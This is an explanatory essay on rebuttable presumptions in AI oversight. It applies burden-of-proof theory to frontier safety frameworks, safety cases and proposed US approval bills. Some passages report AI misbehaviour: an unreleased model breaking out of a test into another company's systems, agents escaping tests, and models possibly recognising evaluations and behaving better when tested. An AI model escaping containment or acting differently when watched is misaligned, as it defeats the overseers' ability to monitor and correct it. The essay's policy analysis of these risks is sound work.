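# Rebuttable presumptions in AI oversight rules

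## What a rebuttable presumption is and how to choose one

A rebuttable presumption is a rule that requires a decision-maker to treat one fact as true once someone has shown another, until the party this disadvantages disproves it. Courts have long used such rules for everyday questions, such as whether a letter arrived, a missing person is dead or a marriage is valid. Legislators, regulators and AI companies now apply them to AI. A rule might presume that a model is dangerous because of the amount of computation used to train it, that a chip falls under export controls, or that a developer (the organisation that trained a model) caused a harm. Each such rule settles in advance who loses when nobody can establish the truth. This matters a good deal in AI, where rule-makers usually know less than the firms they regulate.

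### The parts of a presumption

Suppose two people dispute whether they have a contract. One made a written offer. The other claims to have accepted it by letter, but the first says no letter came. Suppose also that contract law counts an acceptance only if it arrives. The sender's secretary testifies to copying the address from the offer, putting on the right postage and mailing the letter, but no witness saw it delivered. Under California's Evidence Code, a court presumes that a correctly addressed and properly mailed letter reached its destination. Méndez (2003) works through this case step by step in *Presumptions and Burden of Proof*, and any rule of this kind has the same parts. The right-hand column below gives an invented AI rule for comparison.

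| Part | The posted letter | An invented AI rule |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger (lawyers call it the basic fact) | The sender addressed the letter correctly and mailed it properly | A developer trained a model with computation above a set limit |
| Presumed fact | The letter arrived | The model is dangerous |
| Who must rebut | The addressee | The developer |
| Rebuttal standard | Enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the letter never came | Whatever strength of evidence the rule demands |
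| Who decides | The judge rules on whether there is enough evidence, the jury on the fact | A regulator |
| If rebuttal fails | A jury that accepts the mailing must also accept the arrival | The developer may not release the model |

The addressee can also dispute the trigger. If the secretary once admitted to having no memory of mailing the letter, the jury has to decide whether anyone mailed it. Méndez points out that this only puts the trigger in doubt and does not rebut the presumed fact. The developer in the right-hand column can likewise either show that the model is safe or dispute how much computation went into it. Disputing the computation may well be cheaper, but it gives the regulator no information about whether the model is dangerous.

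### Production and persuasion

Lawyers use "burden of proof" for two different duties. The burden of production is the duty to offer some evidence on a point or lose on it. The burden of persuasion is the duty to convince the decision-maker, and the party who bears it loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. American courts commonly use one of three standards for how convinced the decision-maker must be: a preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not), clear and convincing evidence, or proof beyond a reasonable doubt.

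James Thayer, writing in 1898, thought a presumption should shift only the first of the two burdens. On his view, an addressee who offers no evidence loses the point if the jury believes that the sender mailed the letter. But once the addressee gives evidence that could support a finding of non-arrival, "the rule of presumption has vanished", and the judge tells the jury nothing about it. The sender must then persuade the jury in the ordinary way. Lawyers call this the bursting-bubble theory. The presumption disappears even if the jury believes none of the addressee's evidence.

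Half a century later Edmund Morgan argued that this gave presumptions too little effect. He thought the same considerations of fairness, policy and probability that lead lawmakers to create a presumption also justify making the other side lose if it fails to convince. Méndez illustrates this stronger version with a speeding driver who injures someone. California presumes that a driver who broke a safety ordinance was negligent, if the ordinance was meant to prevent that kind of injury. The driver must then convince the jury, by a preponderance of the evidence, that breaking the limit was reasonable in the circumstances, rather than just offer some evidence of careful driving.

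California kept both types of presumption. Thayer's type removes the need to prove things that are probably true and that nobody is likely to dispute. Morgan's type advances some policy beyond the case at hand, as does the presumption that a person unheard of for five years is dead. That presumption may well be wrong as a matter of probability, since many people who disappear could expect to live for decades, but it allows estates to be distributed and families to get on with their lives.

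The federal courts follow something close to Thayer's view. In civil cases, *Rule 301* of the US Federal Rules of Evidence gives the disadvantaged party the burden of producing evidence but leaves the burden of persuasion where it started. The advisory committee that drafted the rules had proposed Morgan's version and dismissed the bursting bubble as too "slight and evanescent". The House of Representatives preferred a compromise in which a presumption would survive contrary evidence and count as evidence itself. The Senate objected that a presumption is a way of dealing with evidence, not evidence itself, and its version became law in 1975. Even after the presumption is rebutted, the judge may still tell jurors that they may infer arrival from mailing.

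The rule does not apply where a federal statute provides otherwise. Congress could therefore put the burden of persuasion on AI developers, but it would have to write that into the statute. If it wrote only that courts shall "presume" a model dangerous, developers would probably bear only the burden of producing evidence to rebut the presumption.

There was once some doubt about whether a legislature could go that far against a whole industry. In 1910 the Supreme Court upheld a Mississippi statute that treated an injury from a running train as evidence of the railway's negligence, in part because the railway had only to produce some evidence to the contrary. In 1929 it struck down a Georgia rule that made the railway prove its own care, holding that a collision at a crossing has no rational connection with anyone's negligence. The committee behind Rule 301 found the two decisions confusing,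 and considered that a 1959 case had removed any constitutional doubt about shifting the burden of persuasion in civil cases. Whatever its legal force, a rational connection is still a sensible requirement for a trigger, because a compute limit that has little to do with danger will burden the wrong firms.

### How it differs from a ban, a licence and a safe harbour

A developer cannot rebut a flat ban by showing that its system is harmless. A conclusive presumption has the same effect because no evidence can overturn it. California's law revisers conceded that such presumptions are really rules of substantive law written as rules of evidence.

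Strict liability makes a developer pay for a harm no matter how careful it was, whereas a presumption of negligence lets the developer avoid liability by proving that it took care. A licensing requirement bars an activity until an authority permits it, case by case. Licensing schemes often contain a presumption, since the applicant usually has to show that it qualifies, but a presumption can also work without an application, such as in a lawsuit, at a customs post or in a company's own release procedure.

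A safe harbour protects a firm that meets stated conditions, even if an opponent could show that the firm was careless. A rebuttable presumption of reasonable care gives weaker protection, because the opponent can still prove carelessness.

### Putting the burden on the party that holds the evidence

One reason to set a default against a party is that it has the evidence. Hay and Spier (1997), in *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation*, turned this old idea into a formula for assigning the burden of production, which they call the "burden of proof", so that it costs as little as possible to get the facts before a court. In their model, the party with the burden presents evidence only when the evidence favours it, and the other party presents none. If the claimant has the burden, the expected cost is therefore the probability that the disputed event happened times the claimant's cost of showing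 that it did. If the defendant has the burden, the expected cost is the probability that the event did not happen times the defendant's cost of showing that it did not. The burden should go to the party with the lower expected cost.

The formula explains much of existing law. A warehouse that returns damaged goods must produce evidence that it was not negligent, because it knows what happened on its premises. Taxpayers in the US Tax Court have to prove their figures because they kept the records.

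Who should bear the burden of proof depends on how common dangerous models are as well as on who can get the evidence more cheaply. Suppose a regulator would spend $2 million to show that a model is dangerous, and its developer would spend $200,000 to show that it is safe. If one model in five is dangerous, putting the burden on the regulator costs an average of $400,000 per model and putting it on the developer costs $160,000, so the developer should bear it. If only one in twenty is dangerous, the averages are $100,000 and $190,000, so the regulator should bear it. A presumption of danger makes every developer of a safe model pay to prove that it is safe, so the average cost rises with the share of models that are safe.

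Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner gave a related reason from contract law in *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts* (1989). Most default terms in contracts copy what the parties would probably have agreed. Ayres and Gertner argued that courts should sometimes choose a term that at least one party dislikes, which they called a penalty default, so that this party has to reveal what it knows to avoid it. Their best-known example is the English case of *Hadley v Baxendale* (1854), in which a carrier was late delivering a mill's broken crankshaft and the mill stood idle. The miller could not recover the lost profits because the carrier had no reason to foresee them. Under that default, a customer with an unusual amount at stake has to tell the carrier, who can then take more care or charge more.

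A presumption of danger can do the same to a developer with private test results. It also makes a developer's failure to disclose those results informative. Hay and Spier observe that if a court knows a defendant could have produced perfectly reliable evidence of its care and did not, the court can conclude that the defendant was negligent, whatever level of certainty the law requires.

Their model may not fully carry over to AI, because it assumes that both sides know what the evidence shows and that the court sees all of it or none. They defend the second assumption by supposing that if one party presents evidence selectively, the opponent will supply the rest. A regulator with no access to a developer's internal tests cannot do that. A worse problem is that the developer may not know what the evidence would show either. If no test can yet establish whether a model has some dangerous ability,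 developers of safe and unsafe models will be equally silent, and a default against them will not produce any evidence.

*A Primary Activity Approach to Proof Burdens* (Sanchirico, 2008) raises a different objection. It argues that litigation exists to influence what people do before anyone sues, and that when a dispute concerns one party's conduct, putting the burden of proof on the other party does the most to improve incentives. Hay and Spier had found that the assignment of the burden doesn't affect how careful people are, but only under assumptions that include an efficient legal standard of care and cheap evidence. Sanchirico's result seriously challenges the hope that presuming developers negligent will make them careful. It matters much less in deciding whether to release a system, because the aim there is to stop a dangerous release before it happens.

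### Weighing the two errors

The other main reason for a default is that one kind of mistake does more harm than the other. Kaplow (2012), in *Burden of Proof*, complains that lawyers have hardly examined this, and draws a comparison with medicine. No doctor would operate whenever a disease is more than 50 per cent likely and send everyone else home. A risky and expensive treatment calls for near certainty that the patient will benefit, while a vitamin may be worth taking on a small chance. Kaplow argues that the same reasoning applies to licences, drug approvals and other decisions about future conduct. An examiner should be much surer of a driver who will carry hazardous cargo than of one who wants an ordinary licence.

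Kaplow's full calculation for such decisions counts how many harmful and harmless acts come up for approval, how strongly the evidence separates them, and what is at stake in each. For a single AI system it reduces to a comparison of two expected costs. Let *B* be the cost of holding back a system that is in fact safe, *L* the net loss from releasing one that is unsafe, and *p* the probability that this one is unsafe. Releasing it costs *p* × *L* on average, and holding it back costs (1 − *p*) × *B*. Holding back is cheaper when

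*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *B*, or, rearranged, when *p* > *B* / (*B* + *L*).

The rule is to presume a system unsafe when the probability of danger exceeds *B*/(*B* + *L*). If the two errors cost the same, the threshold is 50 per cent, which is the ordinary civil standard of proof. If *B* is $10 million and *L* is $1 billion, the threshold is 10/1,010, or about 1 per cent.

Now suppose that 20 per cent of systems of this kind are unsafe, so the odds of danger are 1 to 4. Releasing one untested would cost $200 million on average and holding it back $8 million, so the presumption of danger is right. Release becomes the cheaper choice only when the odds of danger fall to *B* to *L*, which is 1 to 100. Evidence that overturns the presumption must therefore shrink the odds by a factor of at least 25. By Bayes' rule, a piece of evidence divides the odds of danger by the number of times more likely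 it is to come from a safe system than from an unsafe one. The developer therefore needs evidence that is at least 25 times more likely to come from a safe system.

If a test passes 95 per cent of safe systems and 5 per cent of unsafe ones, a safe system is only 19 times as likely to pass as an unsafe one. Out of 1,000 systems, 760 of the 800 safe ones would pass, and so would 10 of the 200 unsafe ones. Among the 770 that passed, 1.3 per cent would be unsafe. Releasing a system that passed would cost about $13.0 million on average and holding it back about $9.9 million, so the presumption should narrowly stand. Making the test easier on safe systems would hardly help, because the ratio would reach only 20 even if all of them passed. Catching more of the unsafe systems, so that at most 3.8 per cent of them passed, would help, whether through a better test or through larger samples and repeated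 testing.

Neither Thayer's nor Morgan's theory works well with these figures. Under a presumption of Thayer's type, a pass on this test would surely count as some evidence of safety, so the presumption would vanish. The regulator would then have to show that the system was more likely dangerous than not, and it would fail because the probability of danger is 1.3 per cent. Morgan's version does no better if the developer need only show that safety is more likely than not, because a 20 per cent prior probability of danger means the system was 80 per cent likely to be safe before testing. To match the costs in the example, the rule would have to put the burden of persuasion on the developer and require about 99 per cent confidence in safety, which is nearer to the criminal standard of proof than to the civil one. Shifting the burden without raising the usual rebuttal standard may achieve very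 little.

In Kaplow's model of approvals, the choice of default makes no difference because the tribunal has the evidence either way. The default matters when someone has to gather the evidence, and the costs that Hay and Spier count then become relevant again.

The formula also does not carry over to lawsuits about harm already done. Kaplow argues that the strength of evidence a court demands in these cases matters mainly because it affects how people act beforehand. Demanding weaker evidence deters more harmful conduct, but it also discourages more harmless conduct, because careful firms fear being held liable by mistake. The right level depends on how many harmful and how many harmless firms would change course, which has little to do with how likely it is that the firm in court did wrong. A presumption that suits the approval of a new model may therefore be wrong for a damages claim.

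### When the numbers are missing

Nobody has reliable figures for *B*, *L* and the prior probability of danger for a new AI system. The rule uses only the ratio of *L* to *B*, though, so a regulator who cannot value either error can still apply it if confident that one is a hundred times worse than the other. If the ratio is uncertain, the rebuttal standard can vary by orders of magnitude. The table keeps *B* at $10 million and shows how strong a developer's evidence would need to be, measured as before by how many times more likely it is to come from a safe system than a dangerous one.

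| Prior probability of danger | *L* = $100 million | *L* = $1 billion | *L* = $10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No presumption needed | 5.3 | 53 |
| 20% | 2.5 | 25 | 250 |
| 50% | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |

The test with a ratio of 19 would be more than strong enough in some of these cells and far too weak in others. If *L* has no upper limit, as when people argue that an AI system might end human life, the threshold falls towards zero and no achievable test can rebut the presumption, which makes it in effect a ban. An unknown *B* creates the opposite problem. The developer is usually the best judge of the losses from a delay but has every reason to exaggerate them, and a large enough *B* would justify releasing almost anything.

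The prior is probably the hardest of the three. Kaplow insists that decisions about future conduct require one, just as a doctor must know how common a disease is to interpret a test result. Doctors can estimate that from past patients, but a new kind of AI system may have no comparable population, and experts disagree about whether the most serious dangers exist.

One response is to act without a probability. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that international law already obliges states to do so. They rely on the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty does not excuse delay when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage. They also report the standard objection, pressed by Cass Sunstein, that the principle is paralysing if taken strictly, because it forbids regulation as well as inaction. Holding AI systems back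 may also cause serious harm of unknown probability, for instance if one of them would have found a treatment for a disease. The principle is a fair argument for putting the burden on developers while the facts are unclear, but it does not specify what a developer would have to show to rebut the presumption.

A regulator can, however, calculate how low the prior must be to justify release. If *L* is a hundred times *B*, a pass on the test above justifies release only if fewer than about 16 per cent of such systems are unsafe to begin with. People who cannot agree on the prior may still agree on whether it is above or below 16 per cent.

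## Company frameworks that treat a model as dangerous until the danger is ruled out

AI companies wrote presumptions of danger into their own policies before any legislature imposed one on them. A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy for keeping its most capable models from causing a catastrophe. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research institute GovAI counts 11 other companies that have since adopted similar policies. It also notes that rules in California, New York and the EU build on these frameworks.

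### Safeguards once danger is shown, or until it is ruled out

A framework ties safeguards to test results. The developer names a dangerous ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and sets a capability threshold, the degree of that ability at which its ordinary precautions would no longer be enough. It then runs evaluations, which range from exam questions to trials in which people attempt dangerous planning tasks with and without the model. A model that reaches the threshold needs stronger safeguards before release and, at the highest thresholds, during training too. These include measures against misuse by customers, such as filtering the model's answers, and protection against theft of the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, since a thief could run the model without filters.

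Evaluations often fail to settle whether a model has reached the threshold, and a framework can deal with that uncertainty in two ways.

| What the evaluations establish | Rule that waits until danger is shown | Rule that applies until danger is ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| The model has the dangerous ability | Stronger safeguards | Stronger safeguards |
| The evidence does not settle it | Ordinary safeguards | Stronger safeguards |
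| The model clearly lacks the ability | Ordinary safeguards | Ordinary safeguards |

The rules differ only in the middle row, but more models fall into that row as they improve. A developer can stop testing if a weak model fails the easy tests. Once a model is strong enough to pass them, the developer has to find out whether it would help someone in a laboratory. That work is slow and expensive, and some of it is too dangerous to try.

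Under the policy described in Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections*, published in May 2025, the company had to apply the higher standard to any model that reached a threshold and to any model it had "not yet determined" to be sufficiently far below one. Anthropic had to start making that determination, through a full assessment, once a model had at least four times the effective compute (computation adjusted for better algorithms) of the last one assessed, or six months' worth of accumulated improvements.

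A rule that requires safeguards is easier to justify than one that blocks release, because a mistake wastes only the money spent on safeguards. In the formula for weighing the two errors, *B* is then the cost of the safeguards and *L* is the loss they would prevent. If safeguards cost $1 million and would prevent a dangerous model from causing a $1 billion loss, a 0.1 per cent probability of danger is enough to justify requiring them.

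### Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT Agent

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) Standard. It had released all its earlier models under ASL-2, which covers training a model to refuse dangerous requests and defending its weights against opportunistic thieves. ASL-3 aims to withstand sophisticated non-state attackers. The relevant threshold was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical education make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

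The most telling evidence in the system card, the report on a model's abilities and risks that developers publish at release, came from a trial in which participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25 per cent on average. Those who also had Opus 4, with its safeguards removed, scored 63 per cent, about two and a half times as much. The averages had margins of 13 points either way, and producing a good plan is still far from producing a weapon. Anthropic concluded that it could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, but it did rule out the need for anything stronger than ASL-3.

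Anthropic therefore added classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that screen prompts and answers in real time and block a narrow class of weapons-related content. It offered rewards to people who found ways around them. It also protected the model's weights with more than 100 security controls, including limits on how fast data can leave its systems, so that a thief would take longer to copy a large model and be easier to catch. The classifiers block some legitimate questions and use some extra computing, but Anthropic did not have to withhold the model. Under the policy then in force, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision. Anthropic would keep testing and might remove the protections if it concluded that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

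Anthropic's explanation for applying ASL-3 is not quite consistent. The policy required ASL-3 for a model that the company could not place sufficiently far below the threshold, yet Anthropic also described the step as "proactive" and said the policy allowed it. If the policy required the step, the decision is evidence that a written presumption can bind a company, but if the step was voluntary, it shows only what Anthropic thought wise in May 2025.

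Two months later OpenAI faced a similar problem with ChatGPT Agent, which can browse websites, run code and carry out multi-step research. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, revised in April 2025, sets the company's capability thresholds. OpenAI may not release a model with High capability until it has sufficiently minimised the risks. A model with Critical capability also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. In biology, High means that a model could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm. The system card, *ChatGPT agent*, acknowledges that OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that the model could do this, but OpenAI treated it as High anyway.

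OpenAI faced much the same uncertainty as Anthropic. Fortune (2025) reported that Boaz Barak, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, said the company could not be sure that the model would enable a novice, but that releasing it without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible". OpenAI released it with training to refuse prompts that might serve a bioweapon project and with systems that flag suspicious requests for expert review. For such decisions, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the result.

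*Risky Business*, from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, called the classification a significant step. OpenAI soon repeated it for its next flagship model, *GPT-5*, whose system card gives the same reason in nearly the same words. Writing about cybersecurity, Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI*, reported that by December 2025 the company was assuming that new models in general could pose a high risk. That is close to a standing presumption. But OpenAI wrote in both system cards that it had "chosen" a precautionary approach, so it could drop the approach without amending its policy.

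### The safety case as a rebuttal

To overturn a presumption of danger, a developer needs an argument as well as test scores. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power use a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Joshua Clymer and colleagues adapted the method to AI in *Safety Cases* (2024). The developer lists the outcomes it must prevent, divides the system and its surroundings into parts, and argues that neither the parts nor their interactions would cause those outcomes.

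Clymer and colleagues distinguish four types of argument. An inability argument is that the model could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting. A control argument is that measures around the model would stop it from causing one. A trustworthiness argument is that the model could cause one but would behave as its developers intend. A deference argument is for systems that people can no longer assess themselves, and it relies on the judgment of AI advisers that the developer has good reason to trust. Clymer and colleagues expect developers to use these arguments roughly in that order as models become more capable.

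Threshold evaluations like Anthropic's are inability arguments, meant to show that a model cannot cause harm. When they fail, as they did for Opus 4, the developer has to concede that the model may be capable of harm and argue that harm will not follow. That second claim is much harder to check, because evidence that a model is trustworthy comes largely from its behaviour in tests, and a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than elsewhere.

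Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has much the same structure. It makes eight main claims about the danger that a model might pursue harmful aims of its own, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment (a model having aims its developers did not intend) is "very unlikely", and that Anthropic would probably catch some of the remaining problems in time. Four lines of evidence support the claim about unknown misalignment: experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately flawed training, the particular training these models had, and direct assessment. Each alone makes such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they can justify "very unlikely" only if they do not share a weakness, and Anthropic lists a limitation that could affect several of them at once, which is that models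 may recognise evaluations more often than it believes. The report also contains Claude's own review of the assessment, which would be a deference argument only if the conclusion depended on it.

A developer writing its own safety case has an incentive to leave out unfavorable evidence. Clymer and colleagues suggest that someone else write an opposing "risk case", so that whoever decides hears both sides, as a court would.

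*Affirmative Safety* (2024), by Akash Wasil and colleagues, proposes legally requiring developers of high-risk AI to show that their activities keep certain risks below thresholds set by a regulator. The evidence would cover the model's behaviour, internal workings and training, along with the company's security, safety culture and readiness for emergencies. A company without convincing evidence could not go ahead. This is a presumption of danger, with the burden of persuasion on the developer. It differs from the company frameworks mainly in who sets the threshold and who judges the case.

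These frameworks are hard to apply in practice because nobody can yet measure the risks with much precision. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aircraft or reactors, because new and complex behaviour appears at each level of capability.

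### The rules in late 2026

Anthropic's policy has changed the most. Early versions required the company to hold a model back until it had the safeguards for that model's capability level. Version 3.0, published in February 2026, separated what Anthropic would do on its own from what it thought the whole industry should do. *Time* magazine reported that the company now promised to delay development only if it considered itself the leader of the AI race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, is built around regular Risk Reports, a roadmap of safety goals and outside review. The safety levels are now in an appendix.

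Anthropic therefore still has to argue that its models are safe, but failing to make that argument no longer automatically triggers a fixed consequence. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, identifies flexibility as the new policy's basic principle. The policy is closer to a duty to explain than to the presumption under which Anthropic released Opus 4.

Anthropic has nevertheless continued to act before the evidence is complete. One of its thresholds concerns AI-assisted research doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve. In a securities filing of 10 November 2026, Anthropic said it had determined that the threshold was met, basing this on what it expected from future models "rather than on what we have observed from current models" (quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). A day earlier, in the system card for its newest model, it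 had judged that this model alone did not meet the threshold, but called that judgment uncertain. On 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the pause in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which lists the company's voluntary actions alongside proposed principles for legislation.

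OpenAI has moved towards stronger defaults, although its written rules have lagged behind. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* records that in August 2026 the company had preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. It paused work on the model before it was sure. It also announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, most of which dated from 2023 and no longer suited the systems it was building. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the company's first model at the Critical level.

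In July, an unreleased OpenAI model broke out of a test and into another company's systems. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, according to OpenAI's chief scientist, the company had not been monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do. The breach showed the weakness of waiting for proof that a model is dangerous before monitoring it, since a company can underestimate the danger. OpenAI then made monitoring mandatory for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on all models above a certain capability, whether or not its researchers suspect a particular model. This requires roughly 20 per cent more computing for the work monitored.

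OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, extends this presumption of danger to a model's whole lifecycle. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes three stages.

| Stage | Where the model runs | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | In isolated systems without internet access | Containment and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | In employees' ordinary work, with access to the internet, staff messages and source code | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
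| External deployment | With customers and the public | Alignment, classifiers and investigation after the event |

OpenAI does not yet trust alignment (a model behaving as its developers intend) to prevent harm on its own during research, so it contains every frontier model at that stage, even without any sign of trouble. To move to the next stage, a model must pass a safety review of both the model and its safeguards. Before employees may use a model in ordinary work, OpenAI tests whether it tries to evade security restrictions and how easily people can monitor it, and replays records of past coding sessions to see how the model would have behaved. Public release requires further evaluations, a published system card and, for the most capable models, tests by outsiders. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the release.

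These reviews put the burden of proof on the team that wants to proceed, which makes them the clearest presumption of danger in either company's current practice. The amount of evidence they require is less clear. In September OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify its safety cases, and the Safety Advisory Group may examine the decision at each stage but is not always required to. The April 2025 revision of the Preparedness Framework also lets OpenAI relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI says publicly that it is doing so and judges that the overall risk of severe harm would not meaningfully rise. The revision also removed persuasion from the dangerous abilities that the framework tracks.

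Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines dangerous levels of capability, which it calls "critical capability levels." The third version, published in September 2025, calls for a review of the safety case before the external launch of a model that has reached one of them. The company also sets lower alert thresholds so that it can respond before a model reaches a critical level. When Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the alert threshold for help with weapons of mass destruction in August 2025, Google DeepMind added safeguards as a precaution while it continued testing. In practice, this resembles the decisions on Opus 4 and ChatGPT Agent. In an earlier version of the framework, the company had warned that its adoption of some safeguards might depend on whether other developers adopted them too.

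### The company as party and judge

Under these frameworks the developer writes the presumption, gathers the evidence, judges its own rebuttal and can amend the rules afterwards. The developer also has less reason to reveal what it knows, because there is no outside judge to draw conclusions from its silence.

The companies' record is better than you would expect from this arrangement. Anthropic and OpenAI both decided doubtful cases against themselves, but Opus 4 and ChatGPT Agent still reached customers with safeguards attached. Those decisions are therefore weak evidence of what a company would do if a presumption blocked a major product. The real delays that both companies accepted in 2026 are better evidence. OpenAI held back about two weeks of reinforcement learning and postponed its largest planned training run. But the delays followed intense public concern and, in OpenAI's case,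 a serious security breach, and neither company has shown that its written policy would have produced the same result in a quieter year.

The stronger part of the objection is that companies can amend their own frameworks. In May 2025, days before it released Opus 4, Anthropic stopped requiring ASL-3 security to withstand sophisticated insiders. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, an article from that time, points out that such plans remained voluntary. Version 3.0 then dropped the broader promise, and according to thezvi it broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. By August 2026, Anthropic had also revised its thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons.

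*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, written by the person who led the work on the new policy, argues that Anthropic had never irrevocably committed to pausing alone while its competitors carried on, although it was responsible for giving people that impression, and that some of the old requirements were distorting its safety work. GovAI thinks it is better on balance for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it will not follow. These defences are fair, but making them means conceding most of the objection, because a presumption that lapses when competitors ignore it gives the public little protection in a race.

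Outside review could make up for some of this. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest in the company's governance, has had the power to request an external review of a Risk Report and to approve or reject the company's choice of reviewers, according to Anthropic's change log. The trustees can therefore stop the company from picking a lenient reviewer, but a review cannot block a release.

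OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September 2026 to give independent evaluators "employee-like access". *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published in November, names four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Their access is much narrower than an employee's. According to a critic quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), none of them can read the company's internal messages, and only two seem able to talk to staff. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo Research, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to others, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

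Limits on talking to staff matter because employees often know which tests went badly or were never run. A few weeks earlier, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed, one of them a former co-lead of its safety cases programme, had warned about outside access. In Korbak, Wang and Balesni's *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they feared that the company would use their dismissal to end its work with METR or to give outside auditors much less access. OpenAI kept working with METR, but the terms of access partly confirm the warning. Security is even harder to check. *ChatGPT Agent*, an outside review of the 2025 release, described a claim to have met OpenAI's High security standard as "basically unfalsifiable from the outside".

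The law has begun to place slight limits on companies' power to amend their frameworks. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework and, if they change it materially, to publish the new version with their reasons within 30 days. A company may still weaken its framework as long as it meets this requirement. OpenAI responded to the law with a separate document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*. OpenAI (2026) describes the Preparedness Framework as also covering internal practices that go beyond legal requirements, and those practices remain voluntary.

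OpenAI now wants rules that bind its competitors too. It supports mandatory national safety requirements and a California bill on independent safety assessments. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that the company has also proposed requiring all leading developers to show that they have adequate safeguards before they pass each of a series of capability limits. A shared rule would address the complaint that cautious companies lose ground to careless ones. The proposal does not yet specify where the limits would be or what a developer would have to show to pass one.

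## Approval rules that presume AI agents unsafe until they pass a test

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions in pursuit of a goal, with little step-by-step human direction. It may send payments, change software or write to strangers, so a mistake can do damage before anyone notices. Under an approval rule, a developer may not release an agent until an outside body is satisfied that it is safe enough. The rule presumes that an agent is unsafe if it belongs to a regulated class. The developer can offer test results or other evidence to rebut this presumption, and the outside body decides whether the evidence is good enough.

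The idea is older than the bills now before Congress. OpenAI openly advocated licensing for powerful models in 2023, according to *Toward a Federal Framework* by CSIS, a Washington think tank. A year later the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, published a model statute that would create permits for frontier AI and a new federal agency. The blogger Zvi discussed the statute in *RTFB*. A 2025 bill, summarised in AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, would have set up a testing programme under the Secretary of Energy. By then, according to CSIS, the federal government was more worried about overregulation.

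Interest revived after AI agents broke out of tests in the summer of 2026. In July, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. In September, Senate negotiators wanted to give the government a similar power to block models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). In a letter to the Senate published by ARI (2026), a coalition asked for mandatory independent audits and more scrutiny of models before companies use them internally or release them.

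None of these powers creates a presumption of danger by itself. Officials may have the power to shut down a dangerous model, but it stays in use until they act, and a compulsory audit need not have a pass mark.

### The three federal bills

By early December 2026, Congress had three serious AI bills before it, none of which had become law. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would have a new regulator in the Commerce Department set up evaluations of advanced AI, let the government block dangerous models, and let states keep stronger laws of their own. Where each bill puts the burden of proof depends on what would happen to a model if nobody could establish whether it was safe.

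Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a model is released, which puts the burden of proof on the developer. Independent verification organisations, outside bodies that assess developers, would examine the models. Hashim and colleagues call this a full licensing regime and say it would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach, which in June included using export controls against models already released.

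How heavy that burden is depends on the standard for approval and on what happens if the regulator runs out of time. Under the American drug law of 1938, an application took effect automatically after a set period unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected, so the agency had to find the fault. Since Congress changed the law in 1962, a new drug has needed the FDA's explicit approval. An AI law that treated a regulator's silence as approval would put developers in the position drug companies were in before 1962.

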